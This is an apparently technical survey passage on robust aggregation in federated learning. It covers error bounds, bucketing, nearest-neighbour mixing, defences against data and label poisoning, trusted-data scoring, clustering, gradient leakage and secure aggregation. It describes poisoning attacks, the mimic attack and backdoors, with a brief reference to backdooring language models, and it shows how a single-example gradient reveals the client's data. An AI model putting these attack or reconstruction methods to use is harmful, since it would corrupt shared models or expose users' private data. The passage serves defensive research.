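A small push in the same direction every round can do great harm over time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that any method that doesn't track clients across rounds can be left with an error of order ασ²/μ on strongly convex losses, where μ is the smallest curvature. Their remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

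$$u_i\leftarrow(1-\rho)\,g_i+\rho\,u_i.$$

If every gradient uses fresh examples and the model changes slowly, momentum with coefficient ρ multiplies the variance of honest updates by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the variance falls to 1/19 of its previous value and the typical honest deviation to less than a quarter. An attacker's steady push doesn't average out, so it must also fall to less than a quarter of its previous strength to stay within the honest range. With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient provably falls towards zero as training continues.

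This doesn't contradict the error floor, because the proof gives clients an unlimited supply of new examples. As with extra local steps, a client with a fixed dataset can only average out the noise from choosing among its own examples. If σ² = 100 and each client computes its gradient on one randomly chosen example per round, momentum with ρ = 0.9 has the following effect:

| Examples per client | Variance without momentum | Variance with momentum |
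|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 24.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.4 |

A client with one example gains nothing.

Momentum also requires clients to return often. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to include. If 20 of 1,000 clients take part in each round, a client returns about every 50 rounds. At ρ = 0.9, its momentum mainly covers its last ten visits, so many of the gradients were computed on models that are now hundreds of rounds old.

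The proof also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout training. If the malicious clients can change between rounds, the lower bound applies to every method, including momentum. Karimireddy and his co-authors suggest registering participants in advance, which is easy for hospitals but conflicts with the anonymity of most phone systems.

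## How client differences limit robust aggregation

Momentum and larger datasets make honest updates less noisy, but the updates still differ when clients' data come from different distributions, and a malicious client can look like an honest one with unusual data. Allouah and colleagues worked out how much of this difference any robust method can tolerate.

### The breakdown point

Their theorem uses (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, the bound under which the spread of honest gradients is at most G² plus B² times the squared average gradient. Suppose the honest clients' average loss is strongly convex with smallest curvature μ. No method can guarantee a finite error on every such problem unless

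$$\alpha<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Below this limit, which is the breakdown point, any method still has an error on some problems of at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,G^2}{1-(2+B^2)\,\alpha}.$$

The error is the honest clients' average loss minus its minimum. The breakdown point falls from one half at B = 0 to one third at B = 1. The error floor rises well before the breakdown point. At α = 10%, raising B² from 0 to 6 quadruples the floor, and at B² = 8 there is no guarantee.

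The limit exists because the server can't always distinguish a small group of honest clients from a malicious group of the same size. Suppose that only 10 of 90 honest clients have data about a certain parameter, and that the best value for their data is z. The other 80 have a gradient of zero for it. Ten malicious clients behave as if the best value for their data were 0. The server can't tell which group of ten is honest, and since z can be any number, the error has no upper limit. The spread of the honest gradients here is 8 times the squared average gradient, so B² is 8 and the theorem's limit is 10%, exactly the share of clients that the attacker controls. If the attacker controls a fraction α of the clients, such a tie requires B² = 1/α − 2, which is the theorem's limit rearranged.

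Allouah and colleagues assume that G is above 0 because, in their proof, the large group's loss is slightly lower at 0 than at other values. The breakdown point doesn't depend on this assumption, since G is 0 in the simplified example, but the error floor does, because it is zero when G = 0.

Small samples alone can make B large. In the earlier regression with 99 standard normal features, where all clients draw from one distribution, B² was 100/n. The theorem then gives these limits:

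| Examples per client (n) | B² | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 48% |

These figures apply to the hardest problem with a given B, and this regression is probably much easier. B² adds up the spread over all 99 directions, but without label noise, the spread in any single direction is at most 2/n times the squared average gradient. Iterative filtering checks for excess variance one direction at a time, so with enough clients it could probably tolerate a fixed fraction of malicious clients here, regardless of the number of features. The limit matters most when a few clients hold all the information about some direction, as in the example with two groups of ten.

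Allouah and colleagues also proved a guarantee for gradient descent with a robust rule if κB² is below 1, where κ is the coefficient in the rule's error bound. With the smallest possible κ, α/(1 − 2α), the guarantee would hold right up to the breakdown point, but they know of no rule that achieves it. At α = 10%, the theorem allows B² up to 8, whereas the known coefficients allow only 1.19 for the trimmed mean and 0.20 for the median. In the regression, a client would need at least 13 examples to satisfy the theorem's condition, 85 for the trimmed mean's guarantee and 507 for the median's.

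The guaranteed convergence also slows as κB² approaches 1, because its rate contains the factor 1 − κB². At κB² = 0.9, training may take ten times as many rounds as at κB² = 0. It is an open question whether every robust method must slow down in this way.

### Interpolation and redundancy

A model that fits every honest example exactly has G = 0, which removes the error floor. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that training can then converge to a point where the honest clients' average gradient is zero, despite malicious clients. Honest gradients all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so an attack stands out more and more. However, their proof requires

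$$B^2<\frac{1}{60\,c\,\alpha},$$

where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and 1% of clients malicious, B² has to be below 1.7.

Clients with one example each can be very far from meeting this condition. Suppose h honest clients each hold one example, and that the inputs are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. A linear model with at least h parameters fits them all. If r_i is the model's error on client i's example, the average squared gradient is the sum of the r_i² divided by h, while the squared average gradient is the same sum divided by h². The first is h times the second, so

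$$G=0,\qquad B^2=h-1.$$

The breakdown point is then 1/(h + 1). One malicious client among h + 1 already makes up that fraction, so the theorem allows none. To attack, the malicious client copies one honest client's input and gives it a different label. Only one honest client has data in the direction of that input, so the server receives two conflicting reports and has no other data to decide between them.

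Now let k honest clients hold each of these examples. B² falls to h/k − 1, and with f malicious clients the theorem's condition reduces to

$$f<k.$$

If f clients are malicious, at least f + 1 honest clients must therefore hold each piece of information. In other words, the honest clients' data must still determine the model after any f of those clients are removed. *Fixing by Mixing* notes that Gupta and Vaidya's *Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2020) had pointed out the need for redundancy. Gupta and Vaidya's aggregation rule, which *Fixing by Mixing* also discusses, does not guarantee convergence even when all clients' data comes from one distribution.

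Adding clients in the same proportions doesn't provide this redundancy, because f grows along with k. With 10% of clients malicious, more than 11% of the honest clients must hold each piece of information. More examples per client help. If a word appears in one of every 1,000 examples, a client needs about 118 examples to have an 11% chance of seeing it. The median needed 693 examples per client before the same word had any effect on it. A model with more parameters may fit everyone's data, but it does not give more clients the same information.

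The average damage from such a tie can still be small. If labels must be 0 or 1, the server can guess one half, which gives the affected client a squared-error loss of 1/8. With 1,000 honest clients, that raises the average loss by only 0.000125. The error can grow without limit only if the labels are unbounded. Even with bounded labels, though, the model may be no better than a guess for the person whose example the attacker contradicts.

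### Tests with one data point or one class per client

Allouah and colleagues tested robust training on least-squares regression with 7 honest clients, each holding one data point, and 3 malicious clients. The server used the trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing (explained below). Training succeeded against four known attacks, though more slowly than without malicious clients. Older theory could not explain this because it assumed a fixed bound on the spread of gradients, which least-squares problems generally lack. However, these attacks do not cover the worst case, and with 30% of clients malicious, the theorem rules out a guarantee unless B² is below 1.33.

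In a second test, each client held handwritten examples of only one digit. There were 10 honest clients and between 1 and 9 malicious ones, which reversed the sign of their gradients. Whether the server used Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median, training stopped converging once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. The true limit may be lower. If each honest client held a different digit, one malicious client in 11 (9%) could send gradients that contradict those from the only honest client with a given digit.

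### Bucketing

Krum and the medians can ignore a minority of clients even when nobody attacks. Larger batches solve this problem when clients differ only because their samples are small, but larger batches do not make the updates more alike when each client has different classes.

An attacker can exploit differences between clients with what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack. All malicious clients copy the updates of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight. No filter can recognise the copies as malicious, because they are identical to honest updates.

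Their remedy is a step before aggregation, called bucketing:

1. The server shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

Averaging the s updates in each bucket divides the variance by s, so the bucket averages differ less than the individual updates do. But one malicious client can corrupt a whole bucket, so if a fraction α of clients is malicious, up to a fraction sα of buckets can be corrupted.

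The table shows test accuracy in percent on handwritten digits that the experimenters sorted by class before dividing them among clients. In the columns without an attack, there were 20 clients and some digits were much rarer than others. In the mimic columns, 5 of 25 clients were malicious. Each bucket held two updates.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
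|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing improved every rule that had done badly, but none of them clearly beat the plain average. The average holds up unusually well against this attack because malicious clients send only updates of normal size.

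Small clients have a further reason to use buckets. For a fixed number of parameters, the median's error was of order α/√n + 1/√(mn) + 1/n, and the last term, its bias on skewed data, dominates when n is small. With buckets of s clients, the median receives m/s averages of sn examples each, and malicious clients may corrupt up to a fraction sα of them. Substituting these values gives

$$\frac{\sqrt s\,\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{sn}.$$

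As the bucket size s increases, the attacker's term grows as √s and the bias falls as 1/s. The figures below come from this formula and ignore constants, so they are useful only for comparison. With one example per client, α = 1% and a very large number of clients, the error is 1.01 without buckets. The best bucket size is about (2/α)^(2/3), or 34, which reduces the error to 0.09. With 100 examples per client, the best size is 7, and the error falls only from 0.011 to 0.004.

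At α = 10% and n = 1, the best bucket size would be 7, but about 52% of the buckets would contain at least one malicious client, and the median would fail. With buckets of 4, at most 40% contain a malicious client, and the formula gives 0.45 instead of 1.1. Bucketing is therefore most useful when clients have little data and few are malicious.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* raises three objections to bucketing. First, bucketing reduces the variance only on average over random shuffles. In an unlucky round, similar updates may land in the same bucket, which leaves the averages as far apart as before and gives an attacker the best opportunity. Second, the fraction of corrupted buckets can be s times the fraction of malicious clients. Third, keeping the corrupted buckets in the minority limits s to about m/(2f), where f is the number of malicious clients the server prepares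 for.

The result of bucketing can depend heavily on how the updates happen to be grouped, as the five updates from the earlier comparison of rules show. The honest updates were (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 3), with average (2, 2), and the malicious one was (12, 12). Suppose the server uses buckets of two, with one update left over. If the malicious update is left over and the pairs are (1, 1) with (4, 3) and (2, 1) with (1, 3), the median of the bucket averages is (2.5, 2). If the malicious update is instead paired with (1, 3), and (1, 1) with (2, 1), leaving (4, 3) on its own, the median is (4, 3), which is further from the honest average than the median without buckets.

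Nearest-neighbour mixing does not use random groups:

1. For each update, the server finds the m − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of those m − f.
3. It applies a robust rule to the m mixed updates.

In the example, f is 1, so each update is averaged with its three nearest neighbours. Each honest update's neighbours are the other three honest updates, so all four become (2, 2). The malicious update becomes (4.75, 4.75). The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median then all return (2, 2).

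Mixing also reduces the small-sample bias. In the earlier example, 30% of clients have a word in their single example, and the median returns 0 instead of 0.3. Suppose there are 100 clients, all honest, and the server sets f to 10. Each client without the word now averages 70 zeros and 20 ones, which gives 0.22. Most clients don't have the word, so the median is also 0.22. With f set to 30, these clients average only zeros, and the median is 0 again. To protect against a malicious group, the server has to give up the information that an honest group of the same size might hold.

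If a rule has coefficient κ, adding this step gives a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(\kappa+1).$$

At α = 1%, mixing lowers the median's coefficient from 4.08 to 0.41, but at α = 10% it raises it slightly, from 5.06 to 5.39. The benefit is therefore proven only for small malicious fractions, although mixing also helped in tests where 4 of 17 clients were malicious and each client had a very uneven distribution of digits. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy in those tests, in percent, across five attacks. Without an attack, ordinary training reached 98.0%.

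| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

This comparison puts bucketing at a disadvantage, because buckets of two would turn 17 updates into 9 averages, of which 4 could be corrupt. Even so, the geometric median did better with bucketing than with mixing against three of the five attacks, and its low score with bucketing comes from the other two.

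Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows as m²d. For a large model, this is far less computation than filtering, but with 1,000 phones and 5 million parameters it still takes about 5 × 10¹² operations per round.

### Is the plain average better against data poisoning?

The aggregation rules described so far guard against clients that can send any update. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust Than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) argues that such rules are too cautious when attackers can only change labels. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), however, concludes that protection against arbitrary updates isn't excessive when the real threat is poisoned data.

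The argument of Peng and colleagues rests on two distances. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and A the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the same average. A fraction α of poisoned clients can move the plain average by at most

$$\alpha A.$$

For a robust rule, the corresponding guarantee is ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule. Peng and colleagues proved that ρ is at least α/(1 − 2α) or 1, whichever is smaller. The plain average therefore has a better guarantee than any robust rule can have in this framework if A is no larger than ξ. When A and ξ are of the same order, the plain average's final error also matches Peng and colleagues' lower bound up to a constant, whatever fraction of clients is poisoned. The trimmed mean's bound on the squared gradient is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α)², again ignoring constants.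 This factor is 1.6 at α = 10% and 25 at α = 40%.

For softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, Peng and colleagues proved that A is bounded, because the size of the input limits how much changing a label can alter the gradient. They also showed that ξ comes close to the same bound when honest clients differ greatly.

The experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held one class of images, the plain average was the most accurate method for a linear classifier and neural networks alike. When the data was divided at random, most methods did about equally well. When clients differed moderately, defences that discard suspicious updates did best for the linear classifier. In the one-class test, the poisoned client held all the training images of its class, so no rule could have learned that class from honest data. The average's advantage probably came from the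 other nine classes, each held by a single client whose updates a robust rule might discard as outliers.

Farhadkhani and colleagues let poisoned clients follow the protocol but hold any data at all. They measure heterogeneity by ζ², the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean, and prove that every method has an error on some problems of at least order

$$\alpha\,\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

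The trimmed mean with momentum reaches this order even when malicious clients send arbitrary updates, provided α stays clearly below one half. Defending against arbitrary updates instead of just poisoned data therefore increases the server's final error by at most a constant factor. Even if model poisoning is strictly stronger than data poisoning, as Kairouz and colleagues conjectured, it does not change the order of the unavoidable error.

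The two results are compatible because the attacker can change different things in each. An attacker who can alter inputs as well as labels can enter a feature value of a billion, so A has no limit. The plain average then fails, while the trimmed mean still works. If the attacker can change only labels, or the server can keep all inputs within a normal range, A is bounded and the average may be the better choice. If a client makes up its update, only a limit on the update's size would provide a similar bound.

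The papers also measure heterogeneity differently: Farhadkhani and colleagues use an average, ζ, while Peng and colleagues use a maximum, ξ, which can be much larger. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' hardest example, an honest group as large as the malicious one holds data far from everyone else's, and ξ² is about ζ²/α. Peng and colleagues' lower bound, of order α²ξ², is then about αζ², so the two lower bounds have the same order. Neither result shows that robust rules always beat averaging against data poisoning, or that averaging always beats robust rules.

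The plain average seems to suit small clients when only labels can be poisoned. With one example per client, a mislabelled example produces a gradient of about the same size as an honest example with an unusual label, so A is close to ξ even if all clients draw from one distribution. With thousands of examples per client from one distribution, honest gradients are nearly the same, so ξ is small and a poisoned client is easy to recognise. This is an inference from the theory, since Peng and colleagues' clients each held thousands of images.

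The amount of data per client also affects how an attacker should spread poisoned examples. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider a case in which, besides the fully poisoned clients, every other client has b corrupted examples among its n. The best possible error is then of order

$$\alpha\,\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}+\frac bn\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

They conclude that when clients differ a lot, fully poisoned clients do more harm than partly poisoned ones. In the running example, with σ² = 100 and τ² = 1, partly poisoned clients do more harm when clients are larger. At n = 100, ζ² is about 2, so poisoning all the data of 10% of clients gives 0.2/μ, while poisoning 10% of every client's data gives 10/μ. At n = 10, the figures are 1.1/μ and 10/μ. With one example per client, each client is either fully poisoned or clean, so the two kinds of poisoning are the same.

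## Finding poisoned clients by comparing their data jointly

If attackers can only poison data, the server can rely on clients to run a separate test that compares their datasets, in addition to judging them by their updates. Yu and Fang (2026), in *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, designed such a test for systems with many clients and few examples each. Each client has too little data to detect that it has been poisoned, but together the clients have enough to learn the task once the server has identified the poisoned ones.

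### Training a discriminator before the model

In the first phase, the clients jointly train a discriminator, a model that answers yes or no about each labelled example. Let F_i be the share of client i's examples that get a yes, and q_i the client's weight. Training looks for the discriminator whose answers vary most between clients, which means the one that maximises

$$\sum_i q_i\Big(F_i-\sum_j q_jF_j\Big)^2.$$

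The server sends out the current discriminator, and each client returns its F_i and a gradient for improving the discriminator. The server then lowers the weights of clients whose F_i is far from the average. In the second phase, the clients train the actual model with FedAvg, and the server uses the weights from the first phase.

Suppose 50 of 250 clients have the wrong label on every image. A discriminator that detects wrong labels gives F = 1 for these clients and F = 0 for the rest, so F has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A discriminator that detects something harmless, such as even digits, outputs 1 for about half of each client's examples. With 30 examples per client, sampling noise gives its F a variance of only 0.25/30, or about 0.008, so training favours the discriminator that detects wrong labels.

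This fails with one example per client, because every F_i is then 0 or 1 and the variance can't exceed 0.25. The question about even digits already reaches that limit. Jain and Orlitsky's search for subsets with too much variance failed at n = 1 for the same reason.

According to Papernotes' online summary of *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, each client accumulates a suspicion score that grows with its deviation from the average, and the server removes the client once the score passes a threshold. The process stops when fewer than (1 − 2α)m clients remain. With m = 250 clients and α = 20%, this would remove more than 100 clients. Only 50 are poisoned, so more than 50 of those removed would be honest. Honest clients with unusual data are probably the most likely to be removed, because they deviate most.

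### H-divergence and gradient distance

The test is based on H-divergence, which measures how well the models in some class H can tell two data distributions apart. Each model answers yes or no about every example, and the divergence is the largest difference in the share of yes answers:

$$d_H(P,Q)=\max_{h\in H}\big|P(h=1)-Q(h=1)\big|.$$

(Some definitions multiply this by two.) It is 0 if no model in the class can distinguish the distributions, and 1 if some model outputs yes for everything in one and no for everything in the other.

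H-divergence is relevant to accuracy because whether a classifier gets an example wrong is also a yes-or-no question. If H contains that question and the divergence is at most c, the classifier's error rates on the two distributions differ by at most c. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (2021) uses a related measure, HΔH-divergence, which is based on the examples where two models disagree.

Gradient distance adds up differences over all d parameters, and most of these may be sampling noise. Suppose the gradient of one example has a standard deviation of 1 in each of a million parameters. With 30 examples per client, a typical honest gradient is 182.6 away from the average. If poisoning shifts a client's gradient by 20 in one direction, the distance rises only to 183.7. The honest noise in that direction is just 0.18, so a server that knew that direction could easily detect the shift. The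 discriminator outputs a single number per client, and the sampling noise in that number is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.09 at n = 30, regardless of model size.

Iterative filtering also looks for a direction that reveals poisoned clients, but it has to search the gradients again in every round. Yu and Fang's test runs once, before the model is trained, and according to Papernotes each phase needs no more communication than FedAvg.

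The advantage is smaller when the attacker poisons less. If the attacker only relabels 1s as 7s, a poisoned client with 30 digits has about three wrong labels, which changes its F by 0.1. A discriminator can pick out exactly these examples, but it can raise the variance more by also outputting yes for many ordinary ones, and the noise from those could then hide the poison.

### Error rates and the missing α

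Yu and Fang measure damage by attack loss, the model's error rate under attack minus that of the best model in the class. Let v be the VC dimension, which they call d. Without constants and logarithms, the attack loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac1n}+\sqrt{\frac{v}{mn}}$$

if all honest clients draw from one distribution. If they differ, there is an additional term √(1/γ). Here γ is the concentration parameter of a Dirichlet distribution, and a larger γ means more similar clients. Real differences between clients then cause about as much variation as random samples of γ examples would, so γ acts like a second sample size. With γ = 10 and very many clients, raising n from 10 to 1,000 reduces the bound from 0.63 to 0.35, and no amount of data per client brings it below 0.32.

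As m grows, the term with v goes to zero, and the remaining terms match Yu and Fang's lower bounds, which are √(1/n) for similar clients and √(1/γ) + √(1/n) for dissimilar ones.

Earlier lower bounds were proportional to α. Yu and Fang's is too, but the rates above treat α as a constant. Papernotes gives the full lower bound for similar clients as

$$\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)\sqrt n}.$$

The upper bound, by contrast, is the same for every α up to one third, so it does not improve when fewer clients are poisoned. The two bounds therefore match in how they depend on n but not in how they depend on α, and the gap between them is large when α is small.

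The missing α matters because simply training on everyone's data also has a guarantee. If a share α of the pooled data is poisoned and there are very many similar clients, the model with the lowest error on that data has an attack loss of at most α/(1 − α). The table compares this bound with Yu and Fang's bounds at n = 30, with all unknown constants set to 1.

| Poisoned clients (α) | Lower bound | Yu and Fang's guarantee | Guarantee without a defence | Examples per client above which the defence's guarantee is better |
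|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0009 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 81 |
| 20% | 0.023 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 33% | 0.046 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 4 |

For small clients, the defence is therefore guaranteed to help only if a large fraction of them is poisoned, though it may do much better in practice.

The bound of Konstantinov and colleagues shrinks as α falls, but its α term, roughly α√(v/n), grows with the model's complexity v. When there are many clients, Yu and Fang's bound is better if v is above about 1/α², or 100 at α = 10%. Jain and Orlitsky's general method comes close to α/√n without this growth, but it is not computationally efficient. Yu and Fang's method can run as ordinary federated training, although the proof assumes that training finds the best possible discriminator, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

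They describe their method as theoretically insensitive to the size of the model, which is true in the limit of infinitely many clients. With a realistic number of clients, the term √(v/(mn)) remains, and a neural network's VC dimension v is usually at least on the order of its number of parameters. For the next-word model with 5 million parameters and 10 million posts, this term alone would be about 0.7. The theorem also requires n to exceed 1 + v/m, which rules out clients with a single example.

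### Effective poison rate

A backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes attack loss, so Yu and Fang add a second measure, the effective poison rate. A method has effective poison rate c if it gives the same result as it would if every client held one common dataset whose H-divergence from honest data is at most c. For plain averaging, c can be as high as α. The bound on c for Yu and Fang's method is of the same order as the method's attack loss, so with many similar clients it is below α only if each client has more than about 1/α² examples, which is 100 when α = 10%.

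A low poison rate does not rule out a backdoor. In a system with 10 million training examples, an effective poison rate of 0.1% could still mean 10,000 poisoned examples, 40 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor their language models.

### Tests with 30 to 120 examples per client

Yu and Fang tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with flipped labels and with backdoors, and compared it with Krum, the geometric median and iterative filtering. One MNIST test had 200 honest clients and 50 with flipped labels, all drawing from one distribution, with n from 30 to 120. Their method had higher accuracy on clean test images than the other three, and its models gave the attacker's chosen labels less often. Papernotes reports that the method's lead grew as n fell.

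Further tests used 30 examples per client and poison ratios from 0.3 to 0.9. The ratio was probably the share of altered examples within each poisoned client, since the theory allows at most a third of the clients to be poisoned. The method also did best when the clients' data differed.

These results fit the theory, which at α = 20% gives the defence a better guarantee than undefended training when clients have more than 16 examples each. But the smallest clients tested had 30 examples, about 12 times the mean for Twitter users in Sent140. The published plots also omit the plain average, which Peng and colleagues found hard to beat when attackers can only change labels.

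### Clients that do not follow the protocol

The method does not protect against model poisoning. A malicious client could report an F_i close to the average in the first phase, keep its full weight, and control the weighted average by itself in the second phase. A robust rule in the second phase would limit the damage but would also reintroduce the rule's errors on small samples.

Farhadkhani and colleagues found that defences against arbitrary updates are also near-optimal against data poisoning, but their result applies to problems where the server's only information is how much the honest gradients vary. Yu and Fang further assume a classification task and a limited class of models, so their method can use information that a general aggregation rule ignores.

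If clients may send false information, the server needs evidence that they can't easily forge. It can collect trusted data of its own, follow each client over several rounds, or look for groups of similar updates. All three methods can misclassify unusual honest clients as attackers. *Sibai*, an ICCV 2025 paper on detecting poisoned updates, lists this error among the main weaknesses of existing defences.

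### A small trusted dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset and compute its own update g₀ from it in every round. Each client's update g_i then gets a trust score

$$t_i=\max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i,g_0)\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and negative for opposing ones. The server scales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them with the trust scores as weights.

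With fewer than 100 trusted examples and 40–60% of clients malicious, FLTrust trained models about as accurate as those FedAvg trained without an attack. On one MNIST test, the error rate was 4% when 60% of clients colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust. The trusted data must not differ too much from the clients' combined data.

Small clients face a further difficulty because their honest updates are mostly noise, which lowers their trust scores. Suppose σ² = 100, the true gradient has length 1, there are 100 trusted examples, and the noise is spread evenly over very many parameters. An honest client with one example then has a trust score of about 0.07. A malicious update at 60 degrees to the true gradient scores about 0.35, although most of its length points in a harmful direction. If 10% of clients send this update, those clients get 36% of the total weight, compared with 7% if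 each honest client had 100 examples.

Clients with rare data may also lose their influence. A word that occurs in one of every 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of being missing from a trusted set of 100. An honest client whose only example contains that word may send an update nearly perpendicular to g₀, and such an update gets almost no weight.

More recent work relaxes the requirement on the trusted data. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) combine learning at the server with filtering and the geometric median. In their experiments, the server's dataset could be small, synthetic and unlike the clients' data, and the method sometimes improved accuracy substantially even when more than half the clients were malicious. However, the geometric median can discard information from a minority of small clients.

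### A client's history

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) summarises FLDetector, a 2022 defence that predicts each client's next update from earlier ones. FLDetector removes clients whose updates repeatedly fail to match the predictions, then continues training. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach, following each client over time to check that it is really training and making progress.

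Both methods need clients to return and the server to recognise them. If 1,000 of 10 million phones are chosen at random in each of 10,000 rounds, about 58% of the phones that take part do so only once. In *Towards efficient and certified recovery from poisoning attacks in federated learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) also note that identifying malicious clients requires enough updates from them.

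Even if small clients return, their updates are hard to predict. When the shared model moves by Δ, a client's gradient changes by Δ times the curvature of its own loss. In the earlier least-squares example, a prediction based on the average curvature is typically off by 1.41Δ for an honest client with one example and by 0.045Δ for one with 1,000. A client that has collected new data since it last took part is even harder to predict, and one whose labelling rule differs from the majority's may not appear to make progress.

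Steady behaviour doesn't prove that a client is honest either. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) observe in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that existing attacks partly cancel out because they are inconsistent across rounds. An attacker who keeps pushing the model in one direction does more harm and probably looks more consistent.

### Clusters of updates

Clustering defences sort updates into groups and keep the group that appears honest. *SRFed* (2026) uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and its proof of robustness assumes that most clients are honest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that dividing updates into two groups and keeping the larger one discards honest clients even when nobody attacks.

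Their own method requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. In each round:

1. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It chooses a radius from the distances between the known honest clients' projected updates and links updates that lie within this radius of one another.
3. It keeps the cluster that contains the known honest clients, or the nearest one, along with isolated updates that belong to no cluster.
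4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. The server repeats the clustering with these points, which can serve as bridges to isolated honest updates.
5. The server discards everything still outside the honest cluster and averages the rest with equal weights, so false dataset sizes have no effect.

The method assumes that malicious updates differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other. That is doubtful for small clients. In the earlier example, 30% of clients have a certain word in their single example. If nothing else varies and all clients are honest, the updates form two tight clusters. If the server knows two honest clients, there is a 49% chance that neither has the word. The radius is then essentially zero, and the server discards every client that has the word. There is a 9% chance that both have it, and then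 the server discards the 70% without it. The server gets the correct average only if one known client has the word and the other doesn't, which happens 42% of the time.

If the server knows of more honest clients, both groups are more likely to be represented, but it still has to choose a suitable radius. Hospitals can verify a few partners in advance. A phone system that can't recognise individual phones would have to include its own devices in every cohort, and their data might not resemble ordinary users' data.

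## Robust aggregation when the server cannot see single updates

Trust scores, client histories and clustering all require the server to read each client's update. This access is hardest to justify when clients have little data, because an update computed from one or a few examples can reveal those examples.

### What an update gives away

If a client trains a linear model on one example, the server can recover that example exactly from the gradient. Suppose the model predicts w·x + b, with error r = w·x + b − y. With squared loss r²/2, the gradient is rx for the weights and r for the intercept b. The server divides the first by the second to get x, then computes y as w·x + b − r. If w and b are zero and the client sends the gradient (−3, −5, −1), its example was x = (3, 5), y = 1.

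When a client has several examples, the server sees only the average of their gradients, but in a large model that average can contain many more numbers than a single example. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the gradient of a ResNet-20 has about 273,000, more than 88 such images contain. This does not prove that anyone can recover 88 images, but averaging over a few of them doesn't guarantee privacy. Text can leak even more simply, because many language models have separate input parameters for each word. The gradient is zero for words the client didn't use, so it can reveal which words the client did use.

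*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed clients' private data from their gradients, and others in which the server sends out a deliberately altered model to extract training data. Raj and colleagues (2026) still count reconstruction among the serious threats to privacy.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel when the server adds the updates together. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. The masks are 40 for A and B, 75 for A and C, and 22 for B and C.

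- A sends 3 + 40 + 75, which is 18 modulo 100.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 22, which is 87.
- C sends 1 − 75 − 22, which is 4.

The three messages look random, but they add up to 9 modulo 100, the true sum. Real systems do this for every parameter. If a client drops out, the others help the server reconstruct and remove the masks that no longer cancel. With 100 clients, Lycklama and colleagues report that setting up the masks takes only 9 KB and 24 milliseconds per client per round.

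The sum can still reveal that someone in the cohort used a rare word, though not who. If all but one of the clients in a cohort collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum and recover the remaining client's update. In a cohort of only two hospitals, summing does not protect them from each other, because each can subtract its own update to get the other's.

Secure aggregation hides malicious updates as well as honest ones. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop a client from submitting a malformed update. The server can't take a median of the updates or measure distances between them, because each masked update is meaningless on its own.

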